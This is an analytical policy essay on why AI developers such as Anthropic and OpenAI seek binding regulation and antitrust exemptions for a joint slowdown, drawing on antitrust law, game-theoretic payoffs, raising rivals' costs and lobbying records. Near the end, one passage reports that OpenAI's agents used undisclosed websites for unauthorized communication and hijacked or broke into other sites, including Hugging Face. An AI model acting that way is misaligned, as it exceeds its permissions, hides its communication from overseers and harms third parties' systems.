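Developers that wanted to slow down together could sign an agreement, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, such as agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause might count as one, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. A company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk, since it has agreed to nothing, but its payoff in the tables is 0, compared with 4 for a joint pause.

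A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for defectors would reassure a developer worried that others will defect, but they also weaken the developers' legal position because they help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with an auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. Even under that scheme, one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

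Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public. A court might be more sympathetic to an AI developer because AI's dangers are more extreme, but the case could take years, and a developer that lost might have to pay three times the damage. It could ask the authorities for an opinion in advance, but according to Just Security, this often takes months.

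Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would remove part of this risk. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage that would let developers share information about threats. The bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, provided that their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include losing control of a system, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of such harms.

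The companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice before they began, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), covered exchanging information to coordinate a delay but did not mention agreements. By September the Senate bill had become part of an annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

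OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. This seems to contradict Felstead, but the talks appear to have been about cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* points out.

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption from antitrust law because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But the existing guidance, from 2014, deals with sharing information about cyber threats and doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission,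 said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption.

AI companies continued to seek a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about one.

Antitrust law explains these requests for permission well, and it may also explain some of the requests for binding rules. Felstead notes that a statute ordering developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the legal problem, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. A developer that expected regulators to refuse an exemption might therefore ask for a mandate as its second choice.

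PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver. He has also asked for a law that binds every frontier company. If he expected all his rivals to sign an agreement and keep it, the waiver would be enough. OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules while saying that it needs no waiver for its safety talks, so fear of antitrust law can hardly be its main reason for wanting them.

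### Pledges that carry penalties

A government could also enforce promises without requiring anyone to make them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this possibility in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, which extends their earlier simulation of an AI race. In that simulation, unsafe players move faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

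Before each race, two players can agree to develop safely, but the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A player that signs and then develops unsafely may face a penalty that slows it down, while a player that openly refuses to sign faces none. Either an outside institution or the other player can impose the penalty, but a player that punishes its opponent is slowed down too.

Some players sign and keep their word, and some sign to cheat. Others refuse to sign and develop unsafely, or develop safely without signing. Some players keep their word and also punish cheats. Players that want an agreement develop unsafely when they can't get one, so nobody can exploit them simply by refusing to sign.

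Han and colleagues conclude that commitments with penalties lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race they consider. Voluntary pledges need some enforcement to be effective. But penalizing all unsafe development does harm when the risk of disaster is low, because society then gains from moving fast. A regulator may not know the risk in advance, and the voluntary scheme doesn't depend on that knowledge.

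The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table shows why this can work. Suppose that a signatory that races is fined 2.5, and that both developers race if either refuses to sign. Once both have signed, a developer whose rival shows restraint gets 4 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 from restraint and −0.5 from racing. Restraint is better in both cases, so each developer can expect 4 if both sign and 2 if either refuses. Apart from any burden of signing itself, neither can lose by signing, so two developers with these payoffs would accept an enforcer voluntarily.

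This solution depends on the threat to race if anyone refuses to sign. Suppose four of five developers would go ahead without the fifth. The fifth can then refuse and get a payoff of 5 by racing against four restrained rivals, at least until they give up. If the four would abandon the agreement, a fifth developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs prefers to sign. But a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, and so prefers joint racing to joint restraint, would refuse either way. Compulsion is useful mainly against such a developer, or against a free rider that doesn't believe the others' threat.

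None of the 2026 pledges carried such a penalty. Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause, and a company that ignores the White House accord breaks no law. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

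The Banks–Schiff bill might allow something close to the scheme in the model, because developers with an antitrust exemption could presumably write penalties into an agreement to slow down. But the "one company" that worries Amodei could refuse to sign, and binding it would still require a law.

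## Binding rules as a way to raise rivals' costs

A law that binds every developer can cost some more than others. If it costs a company's competitors more than it costs the company, the company may benefit from the law and may lobby for it for that reason alone. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI often mean something like this by "regulatory capture".

### How a costly rule can pay

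Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. A large firm that tries this loses money faster than its victim. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require such losses. The rival cuts its output as soon as its costs rise, so the other firm can immediately charge more or sell more, even if the rival stays in the market. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut out rivals and cost its backer almost nothing.

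Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The small firms sell until the price just covers the cost of their last unit, so when that cost rises, they sell less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit and 20 cents to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by 50 cents. The dominant firm then earns 30 cents more on each unit it sells. But if customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the price can't rise and the dominant firm loses money from the rule.

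Salop and Scheffman mention a legal case, *Pennington*, in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised every firm's costs. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that it hurt small firms more because they relied more on labour and less on machinery than the dominant firms did. Government regulations can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman also show that a rule can raise the whole industry's profits even if it burdens every firm equally. This requires barriers that keep newcomers out, customers who will accept higher prices, and a rule that raises the cost of the last unit produced by more than it raises the average cost.

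Much of the cost of AI regulation would be fixed. An audit or a published safety framework costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer or give a small developer a reason to raise its price. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost helps a large firm mainly by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from entering.

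Suppose a large developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year, while a small one sells $400 million and makes a profit of $40 million. A new law makes each spend $50 million a year on audits, which is 0.5% of the large developer's sales and 12.5% of the small one's. The small developer loses $10 million a year and closes. Half of its sales, $200 million, go to the large developer, which keeps $100 million after the cost of serving the new customers. After paying for its own audits, the large developer makes $50 million a year more than it did before the law.

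| Compliance cost | Who pays it | Small developer's annual result | Change in the large developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Both | Profit of $10 million; stays open | −$30 million |
| $50 million | Both | Loss of $10 million; closes | +$50 million |
| $120 million | Both | Loss of $80 million; closes | −$20 million |
| $50 million | Large developer only | Profit of $40 million; stays open | −$50 million |

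The large developer profits only if the cost is between $40 million and $100 million. Below that range, the small developer survives, and above it, the law costs the large developer more than the new customers are worth. If the law exempts the small developer, the large one pays without gaining those customers.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of such requests in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over the entry of new competitors is one of the things they most want from the state. American airlines are a common example. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated them, did not approve any new major carriers in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

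Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how rules of this kind win public support. Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted a day each week without legal competition. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument for the bans. In the case of AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. But a company can be both, if its chief executive is afraid of a catastrophe and its shareholders would profit from the rules he wants. Showing that Anthropic would gain from a law therefore doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

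The big Chicago meatpackers, such as Armour and Swift, had mixed motives of this kind. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts that they had supported federal meat inspection since 1891, when Congress introduced it because European countries were restricting American meat on sanitary grounds. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, Senator Albert Beveridge proposed stricter inspection at the packers' expense. The packers objected only to paying for it, and the Treasury continued to cover the cost. The economist Patrick Newman, whom the newsletter cites, concludes that the law also extended federal compliance requirements to their smaller competitors.

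The newsletter argues that AI companies are now doing much the same, and stressing the packers' hostility to small firms helps its case. By its own account, access to European customers was another strong motive for the packers.

An industry can also seek regulation to reassure its customers. Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* describes how airline leaders asked for federal oversight in the 1920s, when fatal accidents were routine and there were no standards. They had concluded that flying could not reach its commercial potential without oversight, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. Salop and Scheffman also allow that if a measure makes people want the product more, customers may be better off even at a higher price. A developer whose agents have broken into other companies' systems might want regulation to reassure its customers, without wishing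 to harm its competitors.

### The charge against the AI developers

David Sacks has made the accusation most persistently. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws he thought were damaging start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's transparency law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly.

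Sacks answered Amodei's call for a slowdown on 13 September 2026. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they had good commercial reasons to do so, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge liability claims. If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

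A mistrustful stag hunter would also fail this test, since it wouldn't slow down alone. Anthropic later passed at least a mild version of it by delaying its next model in November. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks still called Amodei's second plan regulatory capture, this time arguing that the makers of small custom models could not afford the fixed costs. If each model needed its own assessment, a firm with 200 small models would pay for 200 assessments, while a firm with one large model family would pay for only one. This would be a serious burden, but only if the law covered small custom models.

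Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission focused more on firms that ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself and naming no company, he said on 15 September that such firms wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two requests could reinforce each other, because the exemption would let the established companies agree to slow down, and the regulations could stop a newcomer from taking their customers while they did.

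But Ferguson and Sacks describe the market very differently. In August Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports. Sacks describes two companies that say their lead is growing. Established firms have more reason to want a barrier in Ferguson's market, where newcomers threaten them, than in Sacks's, where their lead is growing without one.

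Vice President JD Vance's accusation was vaguer. He said the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he didn't name any companies or say what they hoped to gain. On a podcast that week, he compared frontier developers to people who build Frankenstein's monster and then ask for a world government to control it. He also complained that businesses trying to defend themselves against Anthropic's hacking tools could not get access to those tools. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) takes this as a hint that the companies' real target is open models, but in the quoted remarks Vance accuses the companies more of irresponsibility than of trying to burden competitors.

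At least one competitor has objected to Amodei's September proposal. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation, and said the rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere might object because it expects the rules to cost smaller firms disproportionately more, or simply because it wants a say in writing them.

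The developers' past conduct fits the theory less well. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, suspects OpenAI of wanting a "regulatory moat" that only rich companies can cross. Yet most of his evidence shows OpenAI trying to weaken or stop regulation. In 2024, for instance, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The bill might have given OpenAI a barrier against smaller rivals. But liability rises with the damage a product does, so SB 1047 could have cost a large developer much more than audits would.

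### What policy experts said

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely what they thought companies wanted. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and the rest were with researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the 17 were with experts based in Europe. The team did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. It kept the interviews anonymous, and two members coded the transcripts independently.

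The interview study defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This includes rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict, whereas most people in the AI debate use the word only for the overly strict rules that Stigler described. By the broader definition, most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

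Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers weren't trying to protect a market position because their products were not yet commercially successful. An economist said that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense given "billion-dollar training runs".

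The theory gets more support from a former congressional staff member interviewed for the study, who suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Their competitors would then have to match them, while they would avoid new spending. This is almost exactly Salop and Scheffman's product standard, although Wei and colleagues report it in a general discussion of why companies support regulation. Other interviewees thought some companies sincerely cared about public safety, or liked regulation when a competitor was doing something unpopular.

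Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. A company that expected to profit from a strict law would have reason to push for it in private too.

The sample was small and not random, and the researchers warn that companies' behaviour may change once real rules exist. One of the sceptics' reasons no longer holds. By September 2026 Sacks was citing the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of a duopoly, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist's point about training costs has held up better. Another $50 million for audits is unlikely to deter a newcomer that can pay $1 billion to train a model.

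### Exemptions for small developers

The companies' main answer is that the laws they support don't apply to start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

SB 53 supports his view. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach". Its main duties apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They have to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model, but the bill doesn't specify what standards to meet. A developer that passes only the computing threshold has to publish a high-level report.

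New York and Illinois also aim their laws at large developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 impose duties only on model developers. SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. Anthropic's June framework for a federal law has a similar revenue threshold, and OpenAI says the rules it wants should spare small developers and not restrict open models.

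In the example, exempting the small developer turned the large developer's $50 million gain into a $50 million loss. On this evidence, the accusation that Anthropic supported SB 53 to crush start-ups is weak. The law requires almost nothing of start-ups, and even the developers it covers spend little to publish a document.

Sacks was not persuaded, and thresholds do leave some problems. A revenue threshold protects the smallest firms but can move the burden to medium-sized ones. A company whose sales grow from $490 million to $510 million would owe the full $50 million, or about 10% of its revenue, compared with 0.5% for the company that sells $10 billion. Investors in a promising challenger would know this long before it reached the threshold. If computing gets cheaper and the law doesn't change, more small companies will also be able to afford a model that crosses a computing threshold.

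Rules based on capability could reach challengers faster than rules based on revenue, since a model's abilities don't depend on its owner's revenue. The Next Web says OpenAI asked for capability-based regulation in September. Townhall claims that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, a duty that applied to the leaders in January could apply to the makers of open models in May. The safety argument for this is good, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The rule that best fits the danger may therefore also burden challengers most, and a developer could support it for either reason.

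An exemption for small firms doesn't protect a large competitor. According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose, because its open models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company can buy Meta or outspend it. But the usual argument about fixed costs doesn't apply to Meta. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The same expense, $200 million a year, would be about 0.3% of the $60 billion profit that Townhall reports for Meta. According to the same article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has ever made an annual profit, so the audits could be harder for them to afford than for Meta.

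A power to block releases could hurt Meta much more, because a regulator has more reason to stop a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released. If the regulator blocked Meta's model, many start-ups that build on open models would lose a supplier, even if the law exempted the start-ups themselves. OpenAI has said that rules should not restrict open models, but this answers the objection only if the law says so too. The American Conservative complains that Amodei does not mention open models at all.

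### Why the motive fits either game

Let b be what a developer gains commercially from the burden a rule places on others. An enforcer that ends joint racing is worth R − P − k to each developer without b, where k is the cost of the scheme, and R − P − k + b with it. Neither value depends on T, so a developer with a large b may want the rule in either game.

The new term can also give firms that already trust each other and hold back a reason to want an enforcer. If b is 0.8 and k is 0.5, such a firm gains 0.3 from the rule. A sincere request for an enforcer also no longer rules out deadlock, in which both firms prefer racing. With R = 1, P = 2 and k = 0.5, the enforcer is worth b − 1.5, so a firm in a deadlock would ask for one if b were above 1.5, even if it believed AI was perfectly safe.

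AI companies may sincerely want joint restraint without fearing a disaster. Townhall reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026. If both companies could spend less on training without losing customers, they would prefer joint restraint to racing for purely financial reasons. People who call Amodei's plan a cartel mean this kind of financially motivated restraint.

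Two close rivals can't both gain from burdening each other, so this motive leads to a prediction that the two games don't. If Anthropic expected a rule to raise OpenAI's costs more than its own, OpenAI should object to that rule. The two companies have asked for somewhat different laws, but neither has treated the other's request as an attack. If they want to raise rivals' costs, those rivals must be others, such as Meta, the makers of open models or companies that don't exist yet.

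### Telling the motive from the proposal

The details of a proposal are better evidence of this motive than the fact that a company has made one.

| Feature | Counts for the motive | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Small firms and newcomers pay | Only the largest developers pay |
| Type of cost | Fixed sum for each firm or model | Fines and liability that grow with sales or harm |
| Who pays for inspection | Taxpayers | The inspected company |
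| What the rule requires | What its backer already does | Something its backer would have to change |
| Open models | The same release rules as for closed models, whatever the danger | Limits only where a test shows serious danger |
| Evaluators | People with ties to one developer | People whom all the developers accept, or officials |

Anthropic's proposals do fairly well on the first two rows. Its June framework exempts small companies and ties fines to worldwide revenue. Townhall objected in September that Amodei had asked for audits, whose cost a large company can easily absorb, but had not mentioned liability. His November essay supports liability, which answers much of that objection.

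Anthropic's proposals only partly match what it already does. The proposal for embedded evaluators seems to fit the staff member's description of large companies, because Anthropic would be asking the law to require something it has already started doing. But the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying out, and it would bind the leading developers first. If competitors really are four months behind and face no wait until they reach the same level, a 90-day delay could let them close most of the gap. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest this unless it expected competitors to face the same wait once they reached that level.

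Anthropic's case is weaker on the choice of evaluators. In September Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should have desks in developers' offices. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sacks also complained that the same evaluators would end up policing competitors that aren't at the frontier. A rival would have good reason to want a say in who sees its unreleased models, and a law could give it one, even though these ties don't show that METR would be unfair.

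OpenAI's proposals are harder to judge because they are less specific. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company's June blueprint specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would do the assessments. Those details would determine which companies had to pay and how much.

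## Public relations and the avoidance of stricter rules

A law must pass before it can burden a developer's rivals, but the developer may gain from requesting a law that never passes, because the request pleases voters, employees or investors. It may also support a mild law to prevent a stricter one. A developer can have either motive without wanting anyone, including itself, to exercise restraint.

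### Asking for a law that is unlikely to pass

Suppose a public request brings a developer goodwill worth a and raises the chance of a law by p. The developer then gains a + pv by asking, where v is what the law would be worth to it. With k = 0.5, v = R − P − k is 1.5 for a developer stuck in joint racing, in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and −1.5 for a developer in a deadlock, where R = 1 and P = 2. The table uses a = 0.1.

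| How much the request raises the chance of a law | Gain to a developer that wants the law | Gain to a developer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Below about 6.7 percentage points, both developers ask for binding rules. A sincere request would rule out a deadlock, but a request made under those conditions doesn't even do that.

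When OpenAI urged Congress on 9 September 2026 to act before it adjourned, there was little risk that Congress would do so. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had passed a House committee and none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing, though one of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a floor vote in December.

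The November election somewhat improved the odds of binding AI rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majority in the new Senate at 56–44. Most bills need 60 votes there, so at least four Republicans would have to support an AI bill, and the president could still veto it.

A developer that only wanted publicity can be expected to tone down its request as the request becomes more likely to succeed. Anthropic did the opposite when Amodei made his most demanding request four weeks after the election. OpenAI released a statement the same day that named no law. But the odds of success had changed only a little, so this is weak evidence about either company.

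### Supporting a mild law to avoid a strict one

Suppose a developer would lose 3 under a strict law that has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected loss of 1.2. Under a mild federal law that displaced the strict one, it would lose 0.5. Supporting the mild law therefore reduces the developer's expected loss by 0.7, though it would prefer no law at all. If the strict law's chance of passing were below about 17%, the developer would do better to oppose both.

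The saving depends on the federal law preempting state laws. If the federal law only sets a floor and the chance of a stricter state law stays at 40%, the developer's expected loss rises to 1.5, and it will oppose the federal law. It would accept a floor only if the mild law eased public concern enough to bring the chance of a stricter state law below 28%.

None of these numbers depends on what the developer would do if its rivals held back, so the developer can have this motive in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

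Facial recognition provides a precedent. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) recalls that by 2019 many people wanted to ban the technology in policing and other sensitive areas. Several technology companies then stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional. Optional audits would do little about the problem Microsoft had raised in 2018, that companies have no financial incentive to adopt safeguards unless the law creates one.

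### OpenAI's record on particular bills

In the spring of 2023, Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, citing documents that Time obtained through freedom of information requests. In 2022, the company argued to European officials several times that they should not class its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category that brings strict duties such as transparency and traceability. Altman might have changed his mind between then and his tour. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included amendments OpenAI had proposed.

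The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz among those who lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill that it says would have required outside audits and a kill switch for AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in May 2023. As Brennan and colleagues point out, he lobbied against the bill only fifteen months after that testimony, in which he called regulation "essential". A company can favour regulation and still think a particular bill is badly written, but it becomes suspicious when the company objects to every bill and offers no text of its own.

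In 2025 OpenAI came close to doing that. Its March submission to the White House proposed a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" and protection from burdensome state laws (Fortune, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, companies that chose to share data with the federal government would get relief from 781 state bills in return. In the terms of the example, OpenAI wanted to displace the strict laws without accepting even a mild one.

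In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to align the state's rules with national and international standards, and compared a patchwork of state laws to regulations that might have lost America the space race. Lehane suggested in the letter, which PYMNTS quotes, that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A patchwork raises the cost of compliance (k in the earlier formulas), so a sincere supporter of binding rules might prefer a single national standard. But *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical newsletter post, objects that no such standard existed and that OpenAI had put no significant lobbying effort into creating one.

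In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After that vote, it was much harder for companies to get federal preemption of state laws without offering something in return. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which includes mandatory federal tests and a detailed preemption clause, looks much like such an offer.

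OpenAI's behaviour in the states since then fits the theory less well. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the company's plan to pursue national policy state by state while Congress is deadlocked, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". The models it chose included Illinois's approach, which adds mandatory outside audits to what California and New York require. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of the company, was pleasantly surprised. A company that only wanted to avoid strict rules would more likely have chosen the mildest of the three states as its model.

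OpenAI's reversal in September, when it endorsed four California bills, is harder to interpret. The company said it had reconsidered some of them "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", but it also had a reputation to repair after recent embarrassments. The Business Times mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication. The agents had also hijacked a German website, and company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it.

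Public relations would explain a change of position at such a moment, but so would sincere alarm, because the same incidents were both bad publicity and evidence of danger. The Illinois endorsement helps a little in deciding between the two explanations. OpenAI had given it by mid-July, before the public learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that scandal can't have started the company's move towards binding rules.

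Two of OpenAI's four endorsements could hardly have had any effect, because Newsom signed the bills, SB 813 and AB 1405 on independent assessments and auditors, on the day the company announced its support. The other two measures, on biological threats and on chatbot protections for children, were still undecided. Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. That leaves open what the company would want to happen to those state laws afterwards.

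### Anthropic and preemption

Anthropic's record supports the theory less strongly. It asked for changes to SB 1047, including narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. In August 2024, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped weaken the bill, but it did not try to stop the weakened version.

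In June 2025, Amodei published an essay in the New York Times that opposed the proposed ban on state laws and called for federal transparency rules. Brennan and colleagues feared that Congress would pass a law requiring only basic disclosure and then forbid the states to go further, and that a moderate voice like Amodei's would make this seem reasonable.

A year later, Anthropic partly addressed that worry by making its support for preemption conditional on a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. It also wanted "surgical" preemption that left states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and anything else outside the federal law's specific safety functions. Within those functions, Congress could still have displaced stricter state rules, so Anthropic would have faced nothing stricter than a law it had helped to design. Amodei gave up much of that protection in November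 when he said the federal law should be mainly a floor. In the example, a floor raised the developer's expected loss, so a company trying to avoid strict rules would be unlikely to propose one.

The main evidence on the other side is Charlie Bullock's allegation about the industry draft. If he is right, Anthropic privately worked for weaker rules than it asked for in public, as would be expected of a company seeking good publicity or trying to avoid stricter rules.

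### Money in the midterm elections

People connected to OpenAI and Anthropic spent heavily on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the money through two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future. The rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went towards elections.

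| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Success rates are a poor measure of either cause's popularity, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

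Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, lost his congressional primary in June, and a group funded by OpenAI's president had helped to defeat him. A few weeks later, on 15 July, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised New York's legislation as a step towards a common national baseline. This is the closest match in the record to the predicted mixture of public support and practical opposition.

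Brockman's donations were personal, not OpenAI policy, but the company's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that he dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Staff are one of the audiences that a public request for binding rules might reassure, and this episode suggests they can put effective pressure on leaders who disappoint them.

Public First's spending is harder to explain as public relations. A developer that wants its request to be heard but not granted has no reason to help elect people who would grant it. The group's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and would be a strange choice for anyone hoping for a weak federal law. The donations are not much of a sacrifice, however. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amodei's wealth at $19.8 billion when Anthropic sold its shares. At that level, $1 million was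 about the same share of his wealth as $5 would be for someone with $100,000.

Both companies had reason to worry about their image. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. Voters' hostility to AI strengthens both motives, because it makes goodwill more valuable and strict laws more likely.

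### Share sales and the Associated Press interviews

In September the Associated Press asked analysts, former employees and former government evaluators what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Their answers, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, suggest that the warnings were aimed at several audiences.

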